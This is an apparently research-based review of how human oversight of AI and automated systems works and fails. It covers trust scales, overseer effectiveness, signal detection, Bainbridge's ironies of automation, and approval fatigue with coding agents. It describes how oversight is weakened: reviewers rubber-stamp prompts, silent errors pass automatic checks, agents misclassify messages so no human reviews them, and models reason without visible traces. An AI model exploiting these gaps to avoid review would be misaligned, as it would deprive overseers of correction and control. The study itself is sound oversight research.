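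Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, and none of the statements is about being able to intervene. Five express distrust: the system is deceptive, behaves in an underhanded way, and takes actions that will have harmful results, and the respondent is suspicious and wary of it. The other seven express trust: the system provides security, has integrity, and is dependable and reliable, and the respondent is confident in it, can trust it and is familiar with it.

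*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tests this scale on modern AI. In its first experiment, 270 Americans read a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helps choose a phone plan, or an app that diagnoses illness. The AI performed well in some versions of each story and badly in others. People who read about the better system scored 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher on trust, a very large difference. A second experiment of the same size varied the system's integrity instead, with similar results. Trust scores also strongly predicted whether people intended to use the AI.

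So the scale is sensitive to performance and integrity, which correspond to two of Mayer and colleagues' three grounds for trust. The experiments did not vary whether someone could stop the system, so they cannot show whether this affects scores on the scale.

Trust scales have good reason to leave out questions about control, because Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust sets control aside and such questions would mix trust with something else. Leaving them out makes sense for a researcher who wants to know what people think of the software, but it is less helpful to a bank that wants to know whether shareholders trust its whole process for producing notices. If the bank hired a reviewer and its trust score rose, it could not tell from the answers whether shareholders valued the reviewer or thought the software had improved.

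Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, did include control in their trust scale. The scale is for people without expertise in AI, and they developed it using medical apps, mainly for cancer. It has 16 statements, two for each of eight factors.

| Factor | What the two statements are about |
|---|---|
| Understandability | Understanding how the system works and what to expect from it |
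| Technical competence | Suitable methods and accurate results |
| Reliability | Producing the expected results, and responding the same way under the same conditions |
| Helpfulness | Getting effective, responsive help |
| Personal attachment | Liking the system and missing it if it were gone |
| User autonomy | Feeling in control of its functions, and having features one can control |
| Faith | Believing the system over oneself when unsure, and expecting the best result from it |
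| Institutional credibility | Confidence in the maker's reputation, regulation and consumer protections |

Of the statements in either scale, the two on user autonomy come closest to human oversight. User autonomy was not in the researchers' first list of factors, drawn from the literature, and it did not emerge from a survey of 53 people. It came from a focus group of eight students and staff at the Open University, where one participant wanted to be able to turn the system off at will. By the final version, this had become control over "functions and features". A patient could strongly agree with both statements because an app lets her choose which reminders it sends, even if she cannot dispute its assessment of a mole.

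The main test of the scale also provides little evidence about control in practice. Its 300 participants watched a two-minute video of a cancer or health app and then rated the statements. They had not used the app, so they could only guess how much control it would give them. Larasati and colleagues did let people try prototypes in a later survey, which tested whether answers were stable over time.

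On one of the "faith" statements, people get a higher trust score if they agree that they believe the AI rather than themselves when they are unsure of its result. In a loan officer who reviews refusals, that attitude would be close to the automation bias that Article 14 warns about. A bank that chose reviewers for their high trust scores might select those least likely to overrule the software.

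### Fewer checkpoints for reliable agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks, such as sending emails or making payments, as well as answering questions. In some recent proposals for governing agents, human oversight is central to trustworthiness but is meant to decrease. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) bases its framework on three "pillars": transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. Trustworthiness depends on human checkpoints. Large payments and clinical recommendations would automatically go to a person for review, while the agent would handle frequent, low-risk tasks alone.

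Cheng and colleagues propose that people review an agent's work less often as it proves reliable. The agent would first advise humans, then share decisions with them, then work alone within limits while humans reviewed the results, and finally act independently under policies humans had set. Someone with authority would have to approve and document each increase in autonomy, and spot checks would continue afterwards. The proposal is modeled on self-driving cars, where driver assistance came first and drivers gradually did less. The Uber crash in Arizona happened partway through that progression.

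Both papers illustrate the framework with an agent that writes emails. It drafts a message and waits for approval, a person tells it to change the date of an event, and it starts a new draft. This closely resembles the bank's notice, except that the agent's log shows a language model deciding when to ask for approval. The model was instructed to ask once the email existed, which it could easily check in the agent's records. If it were instructed to ask about anything sensitive, it might wrongly classify a message as not sensitive, and the message would go out without a human seeing it. Cheng and colleagues propose using language models to judge ambiguous cases, alongside fixed rules. They did not test whether the framework makes agents safer.

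It is hard to decide when an agent has proved reliable, because much of the evidence comes from its overseer. Suppose, as before, that the bank's software gets 2 dividends in 100 wrong and a careless reviewer catches only 10% of these errors. In 1,000 notices, she will record 2 errors when there were 20. Unless the other 18 are discovered some other way, the software will look ten times as reliable as it is, which strengthens the case for reviewing it less. Spot checks would correct this only if the checker worked out the figures independently.

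An error-free record also has to be long before it is strong evidence of reliability. After 300 notices with no errors, the bank could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 1%. If it then replaced the underlying model, it would have to collect much of that evidence again.

Article 14 seems to conflict with these proposals because it requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's autonomy, which suggests that a more autonomous system needs stronger oversight. The two approaches are compatible if the agent stops waiting for approval but a person still monitors it and can halt it in time. Occasional checks after the agent has acted would not be enough, at least for a high-risk system.

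In March and April 2026, Bosch and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields including banking, defence, telecoms and car manufacturing. Most described a trustworthy system as one that consistently does what it should and nothing else. One, who worked in educational technology, added human oversight to the definition. Another said he did not trust AI at all and relied on human validation, risk assessment and quality checks around it.

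Nearly all interviewees agreed that a human in the loop is the normal arrangement today, and many expected to move to a human on the loop. One retail bank's policy already requires a human in the loop for every AI system. Some interviewees had a practical reason to want fewer approvals, since AI was producing work faster than people could review it. The researchers chose a small sample for variety rather than to represent the industry, so it is better evidence of what experienced engineers expect than of how common the view is. The interviews also do not show that moving to a human on the loop is safe.

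A consultant on underwater robots wanted humans in the loop at the start, and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. He illustrated the dangers with a case in which engineers gave a robot more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle strayed from its route after the third obstacle on a test course and triggered its emergency stop.

An architect of defence surveillance systems saw the law as the obstacle to removing the human. His country requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, however capable the technology becomes. He expected this requirement to change quickly if the country went to war.

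## What an overseer needs to catch an error

A law or company policy can require a person to oversee an AI system, but she prevents harm only if she stops the faulty outputs. The loan officer in the earlier example has to overrule a credit-scoring tool that treats a missing tax return as unpaid debt. To do this, she needs information about the case, time to review it, and the ability to recognize that the recommendation is wrong. She also needs the authority to change the recommendation and a reason to use that authority.

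The officer can stop a wrong recommendation only if all five steps work. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, she would stop about 59% of wrong recommendations. If she had time to look at only one case in five, she would stop at most 20%, however well the bank trained her.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines an overseer as effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have causal power, which means that she can change what the system does or its consequences. She must also have epistemic access, which means that she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do about it. The other two conditions are self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk.

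On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. An overseer who lacks one of them may still be blamed, as the operators were in Elish's cases.

### How each step fails

The officer can act only on the information she receives. Gaube, Langer and colleagues write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that monitoring suffers when signs of trouble are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. At Three Mile Island, the operators had no direct reading of the water level. For the credit tool, useful signs would include its confidence in a score and whether the applicant resembles the people in its training data. Overseers may also get less information about how a system reached its answer, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

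Some errors do not show in any single case. If the tool refuses women more often than men with the same finances, each refusal may look reasonable, and only someone who compares hundreds of decisions will notice. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which someone looks for patterns and can have the system retrained. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient's brain scan, while a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the AI's performance over time. They add a compliance layer, in which someone enforces regulations and contracts.

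Lack of time can undermine both an overseer's understanding and her power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues point out that a person with a few seconds to react to a warning may not grasp it, and that a person with only a split second to override an output may not manage to press the button. Supervisors of some weapons are in this position. Fast interventions can work when the problem is visible at a glance, which a missing tax return is not. For example, Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when someone hits the stop button because a factory robot is about to injure a worker.

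An overseer with plenty of time may still not pay attention. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. They treat this as a loss of self-control, although the job is more to blame than the person.

An attentive officer may still misjudge a case, partly because she has seen the tool's answer. A judge who sees a defendant's high risk score tends to notice the evidence that fits it. Organisations can withhold the output until the person has reached her own view, or make her think about the case for a while before she decides. Such delays seem to help somewhat, but people then like the system less. Sterz and colleagues also note that critics of oversight find it ironic that organisations often adopt AI to overcome the imperfections of human experts and then ask those experts to catch its mistakes.

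An overseer may have authority only on paper. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for actions that seem to influence a system but make no relevant difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or making decisions that the workplace routinely ignores. How much authority an overseer needs depends on the task. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Liu and Xu would vary authority with risk, so that AI could handle basic customer support alone, moderate online content under supervision, and only assist people in controlling a surgical robot.

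Dividing authority between people also creates a risk that each will leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk of diffuse responsibility when they worked through the example of a hiring system with two official overseers.

Finally, the officer may know that a recommendation is wrong and accept it anyway. If she has to write a report when she overrides the tool, but not when she agrees with it, agreeing is easier. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer may avoid an override that she could not explain well. Being answerable for her decisions could therefore make her more careful or more compliant. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can have a similar effect when they reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

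An overseer's other duties may conflict with oversight. A personnel manager who must both invite only the strongest candidates and correct a hiring tool's unfairness may have to choose between the two. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but proposes making the job more motivating and satisfying so that good intentions are more likely. If the job is badly designed, some overseers may also override correct outputs just to feel needed.

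The four conditions help an organisation find what is missing from its arrangements, but they are deliberately vague about amounts. An overseer needs "sufficient" power and knowledge, and how much is sufficient depends on the setting. To find out whether its loan officer catches 90% of errors or 10%, a bank needs a way to measure her performance.

### Signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for errors in AI outputs. The theory is psychologists' main tool for studying how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint sound was present. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the idea to Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century scientist. Fechner proposed that people sometimes judge the lighter of two weights to be the heavier because the sensation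 of heaviness varies at random from one attempt to the next.

Suspicion may vary in the same way. Suppose the credit tool's wrong recommendations make the officer more suspicious on average than correct ones, but some wrong ones look fine and some correct ones look odd. A graph of her suspicion for each group would show two overlapping bell curves.

Sensitivity, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), measures how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones. It is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. When *d*′ is 0, the curves coincide and she does no better than chance, while at 4 they barely overlap.

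She must also decide how suspicious she has to be before she overrides the tool. This threshold is the criterion, *c*, which is unrelated to the *c* in the earlier formula for expected loss. It is measured from the midpoint between the curves, so at *c* = 0 she overrides the tool whenever her suspicion is above the midpoint, and at higher values she has to be more suspicious.

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she overrides:

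hit rate = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)

false alarm rate = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If zero is the midpoint between the two curves, the curve for wrong outputs is centred on *d*′/2 and the curve for correct outputs on −*d*′/2. Each rate is the share of its curve that lies above *c*. The formulas assume that both curves have the same spread, but Wixted notes that the spreads often differ in real data.

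Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that the officer's *d*′ is 1.5. At *c* = 0, her hit rate is Φ(0.75), or 77%, and her false alarm rate is Φ(−0.75), or 23%. She catches about 15 of the wrong recommendations and overrides about 222 of the 980 correct ones. If *c* rises to 1, as it may when she comes to trust the tool, she catches about 8 wrong recommendations and overrides about 39 correct ones. She can still tell wrong recommendations from correct ones as well as before, but she misses about 12 errors instead of about 5.

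Even at *c* = 0, only about one in fifteen of her overrides is justified, because errors are so rare. A manager who looked only at her overrides might conclude that she was bad at the job. Overall accuracy would be just as misleading, because she handles 77% of the cases correctly at *c* = 0 and 95% at *c* = 1, while someone who approved everything without reading it would score 98%. A bank that ranked its loan officers by accuracy would reward those who overrode the tool least.

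Wixted gives a similar example from memory research. One person correctly recognises 84% of the faces she has seen and wrongly "recognises" 16% of new ones. Another has rates of 98% and 50%. Their average accuracies are 84% and 74%, but both have a *d*′ of about 2, so they differ only in how readily they say yes.

A bank could estimate *d*′ by working backwards from an officer's results:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

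where *z* is the inverse of Φ. For instance, the careful employee in the earlier example caught 90% of wrong notices and spoiled one correct notice in 200. If every change she made counts as an override, her *d*′ is about 3.9, so she would have to be far better at spotting errors than this loan officer.

A fair test has to include both correct and wrong outputs. If the bank tested the officer only on wrong ones, she could get full marks by rejecting everything. Wixted says researchers still make this mistake surprisingly often.

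The distinction between *d*′ and *c* also helps in choosing a remedy. Telling the officer to be more suspicious mainly lowers *c*, so she will catch more errors but also reject more correct recommendations. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct recommendations, the bank has to raise *d*′, perhaps through training or a better display. In *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, participants in two online experiments checked information that an AI system had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and the way the task presented information affected how well they detected errors.

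Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, where an overseer's sensitivity can be measured only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. Suppose the tool treats men and women with the same finances alike but refuses a larger share of women, because more of the women who apply have low incomes. If an officer overrides some of those refusals, her overrides count as hits if fairness requires equal approval rates, but as false alarms if it requires only equal treatment of applicants with the same finances.

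### What a review is worth

The officer's best criterion depends on what her mistakes cost. The average value of a review is:

(error rate × hit rate × loss avoided) − (share correct × false alarm rate × cost of a wrong override) − cost of the review

Suppose each wrong recommendation costs $1,000 if it goes through. A wrong override costs $20, perhaps because a colleague has to look at the case again, and each review costs $5. At *c* = 0, the officer saves $15.47 per case by catching errors and loses $4.44 through wrong overrides, so after the $5 for the review, each review is worth about $6.00. At *c* = 1, the officer saves $8.03 and loses $0.79, so each review is worth about $2.20 after the same $5.

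| Illustrative results for 1,000 recommendations | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, out of 20 | about 15 | about 8 | 0 |
| Correct outputs overridden, out of 980 | about 222 | about 39 | 0 |
| Cases handled correctly | 77% | 95% | 98% |
| Value of each review | $6.0 | $2.2 | −$5.0 |

The officer who approves everything has the best accuracy and is the only one who loses the bank money.

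With these figures, *c* = 0 is almost exactly the best criterion. In general, the best value of *c* is:

ln[(share correct × cost of a wrong override) ÷ (error rate × loss avoided)] ÷ *d*′

The officer's best criterion rises as errors become rarer or less expensive, so she may be right to grow less suspicious of a tool as it improves. If the tool improved until only 1 recommendation in 100 was wrong, her best criterion would be about 0.46, and the bank would still lose about $1 on each review.

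The bank might do better to review only some of the outputs. Sterz and colleagues suggest this for hiring, where software could set aside the applicants whose evaluations were obviously fair. Suppose that, in the original example, a filter sends the officer 200 recommendations that include 15 of the 20 errors. At *c* = 0, her reviews would be worth about $9,800, compared with $6,000 for reviewing all 1,000. But she would catch about 12 errors instead of 15, since five would never reach her. The filter would benefit the bank but leave the applicants affected by those five errors worse off.

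The result also depends on whose losses count. An applicant might lose her business because of a wrong refusal, while the bank loses only $100 in interest. If the bank entered $100 in the formula, no criterion would make the review worth paying for. This is a reason to require oversight by law, as Article 14 does, rather than leave the calculation to the bank.

### How many machines one person can oversee

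If the $5 pays for five minutes of the officer's time, 1,000 reviews take 83 hours, or about two working weeks. Robotics researchers face a similar limit when one person runs several machines. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use the title term for the number of robots one person can operate at once.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend on it, including time spent thinking. The estimate is:

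machines per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can run five. While she attends to one, the other four keep working, and it takes her 60 seconds to attend to those four in turn.

An operator can usually run fewer robots than the formula predicts. Interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows, because she has to remember what each one was doing. If interaction time rises from 15 seconds to 20, she can run only four. An operator who does not trust a robot will also step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) adds that the formula assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next in sequence and no false alarms distract her.

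Fan-out measures how many robots a person can keep productive, but it overstates how many she can keep safe. With five robots, she looks at each one for 15 seconds in every 75. If a fault starts at a random moment, there is a four in five chance that she is looking at another robot, and up to a minute may pass before she returns. If the fault does harm within ten seconds, the harm will happen before she looks back at least two-thirds of the time.

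A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that designers can increase it just by making a robot slower. They also describe a robot that seems to be making good progress towards its target but is heading into a dead end. In their experiments, people often noticed such problems before the robot detected them. Someone who has learned to leave a robot alone for longer may notice these problems later.

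### Do people improve on the machine?

Experiments on people who work with AI give a rough idea of how often these conditions are all met. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the loan officer does.

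On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both, scoring 0.46 standard deviations above the people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone. One set of experiments included both situations. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That would fit signal detection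 theory, since someone who knows birds well should have a higher *d*′ for the AI's mistakes about birds.

These results are discouraging for anyone who plans to have people oversee a system that outperforms them, but a person who reduces accuracy can still be worth having. In the illustrative example, the loan officer reduced accuracy from 98% to 77% and still saved the bank $6 per case, because an error she caught would have cost fifty times as much as one she made. An experiment that counts all mistakes equally cannot show whether oversight is worthwhile when a few mistakes are much worse than the rest.

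The overall loss might not last. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments predate frontier language models and mostly involve systems that sort things into categories.

But the loss has persisted in newer studies of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

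That second figure rests on a small share of the data, and the experiments varied widely. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work and included only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to lag behind the newest models. Still, the results of two largely separate sets of experiments agree in direction, and a more capable AI system has not by itself made the combination of human and AI better than the stronger of the two alone.

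In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the bank might gain more if the officer checked documents the tool handles badly than if she repeated its whole assessment.

Explanations from the AI have a less consistent record. They made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason. It re-analysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only 10 had told participants, in at least some conditions, whether their answers were right. People who received explanations without this feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of human or AI alone.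 Those who received both did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty was wide enough to include no gain. None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

People need to find out when an AI system is wrong before they can learn what its errors look like. A loan officer often cannot find out. If she upholds the system's refusal, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, and if she overrides it, she may wait years to find out. The bank could give her faster feedback by adding past cases with known outcomes to her work and telling her afterwards which ones she got wrong.

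## How trust in a system weakens its oversight

A loan officer who rarely finds out when her credit-scoring tool was wrong will remember it as mostly right, which gives her a reason to trust it. The more she trusts it, the less closely she is likely to check it.

Suppose the tool improves, so that 2 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong instead of 20. An officer who reviews 25 cases a day used to meet a wrong recommendation every two days, and now meets one about once a month. She comes to trust the tool and reads each case faster. She also needs to be more suspicious before she overrides it, so her criterion, *c*, rises. Because she no longer works through applications herself, she gets worse at telling good ones from bad ones, so her sensitivity falls too. When a wrong recommendation arrives, she approves it. Nobody tells her it was wrong, so she remembers it as correct and trusts the tool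 a little more.

The bank may still be better off. The officer used to catch about 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 cases and let 5 through. If she now catches only 10% of the errors, fewer than 2 get through per 1,000 cases, because the tool makes so few mistakes. The danger is that the tool gets worse while her habits stay the same. If the bank starts lending to customers whom the tool handles badly, and the error rate returns to 20 in 1,000, about 18 errors will get through.

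### Bainbridge's ironies

Most of this reasoning is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by for emergencies. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to eliminate them, but that designers also make errors and leave operators the tasks they did not know how to automate. Operators are usually left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

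Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and it settles quickly, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After years of only watching a computer run the process, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Takeovers also usually happen when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

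An operator's knowledge of the process fades as well. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Many of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run plants by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would not have their skills. An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to learn it, but someone responding to a sudden failure has to act without that knowledge.

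Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Managers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". If the computer decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. And if managers bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when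 the two disagree.

Little of Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" depends on trust. She wrote that operators will not monitor a system effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time, but an operator who distrusted the computer would still lose concentration and get out of practice. Distrust also causes problems. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual. In a study she cited, a computer aid made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to his work.

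Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. If a failure would develop within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators hardly ever have to intervene.

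### Experiments on trust and intervention

In *Trust in Automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), participants supervised a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and rated how much they trusted its automation. They could leave a task to the automation or do it by hand. They used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

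Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to separate components. Operators may therefore watch a machine closely after noticing a harmless fault, but hardly watch one whose harmful fault is hidden from them.

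*Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (Lee and Moray, 1994) used a similar simulated plant and found that trust alone did not explain when people took over. People generally used automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability to run the plant manually, and manual control when the reverse was true. Some also leaned towards manual control throughout.

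This can weaken oversight in a second way. A loan officer who notices that her skills are fading may defer to the tool more, even if she trusts it no more than before. If she doesn't notice, she may keep confidently overriding it and be wrong more often. She needs an accurate sense of her own skill as much as of the tool's reliability.

Trust appears to play a similar role with newer AI. In the story-based experiments in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, the AI's performance predicted whether people intended to follow its advice, but it was no longer a significant predictor after controlling for trust scores. Because these experiments measured intentions about imaginary systems, they are weaker evidence than what people did in the pasteurisation plant.

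### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes between misuse and disuse, which Lee and See later connected to over-trust and under-trust. It identifies false alarms as a common cause of disuse. When danger is rare, even an accurate alarm can give mostly false warnings, just as most of the loan officer's overrides were unjustified. People may then start to ignore the alarm.

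Parasuraman and Riley also used the word "abuse" for automating a task without regard for how this affects the people who work with the machine. This puts some of the responsibility for misuse and disuse on designers and managers. For example, a bank that gives its officer 200 reviews a day makes misuse likely.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on inadequate checking of automated systems. Complacency means monitoring automation too little, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice. A loan officer makes an omission error if she does not check a forged payslip because the screening tool did not flag it, and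 a commission error if she refuses a good applicant on the tool's advice.

Their review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. They explained both mainly in terms of attention. If that is right, a warning about bias will do little to help someone who has too much else to look at. This casts doubt on Article 14's reliance on overseers being aware of the bias.

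### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents give an overseer many more decisions to check. The credit-scoring tool makes one recommendation per applicant, while a coding agent may read files, change them and run dozens of commands to complete a single request. One such agent is Claude Code, made by the American AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file, though users could set it to approve everything automatically.

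Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with its models. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40%, a level they reached after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

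Anthropic suggested that the gradual rise in automatic approval reflects growing trust, though some users may just be changing a default setting they never wanted. Fatigue is another possible cause. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

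Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on approval fatigue. The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

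The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most users. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different testers rather than tracking individuals as they tire. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic filter. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the result is so low that these reservations probably don't change the conclusion. People can do better when spotting danger is the whole task. In a timed browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players caught about two in three threats.

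Anthropic also reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if 1 command in 100 were dangerous. A more useful comparison is that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, but a prompt to run a short setup script looks routine and doesn't show what the script contains.

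### From approving each step to watching

An experienced user who stops approving each action may still be overseeing the agent, but in a different way. Anthropic interprets its own data this way and argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. New users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step first, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. As users gain experience, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop, as defined earlier.

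Other research supports parts of this reading. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed its work afterwards. A count of approvals doesn't measure these kinds of oversight. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and left about 80% of the decisions about how to do it to the agent. People who knew more about the task let the agent do more per instruction and still succeeded more often.

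Experienced users interrupt a larger share of turns, but they may not be watching more closely, because their turns may contain more actions. In that analysis, each instruction led to about 5 actions when the user was a novice at the task and about 12 when the user was an expert. If turns lengthen in the same way as people gain experience with the agent, interrupting 5% of turns means one interruption per 100 actions for new users, and interrupting 9% means one per 133 for experienced users. This comparison is rough, because knowing a task is different from being used to an agent, but it shows that interruptions per turn can rise while interruptions per action fall.

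People also interrupt agents for reasons other than safety. According to The Decoder, the most common reasons in the Claude Code data were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. More had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

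Wu and colleagues also found no sign in the survey that developers compensate for giving agents more autonomy. Those who granted more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review, and no more likely to use other safeguards. Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Their code review could miss harmful actions, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

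In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because people who use agents more may both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative.

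In a laboratory study that measured oversight more directly, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each work on six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that an automatic check caught, and in two it had a "silent" error that the check missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass the check and still be wrong.

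| Silent errors | Share that participants found and fixed |
|---|---|
| All | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| First round of three tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round, after seeing first-round results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Straight after a visible error | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After a visible error and then one correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

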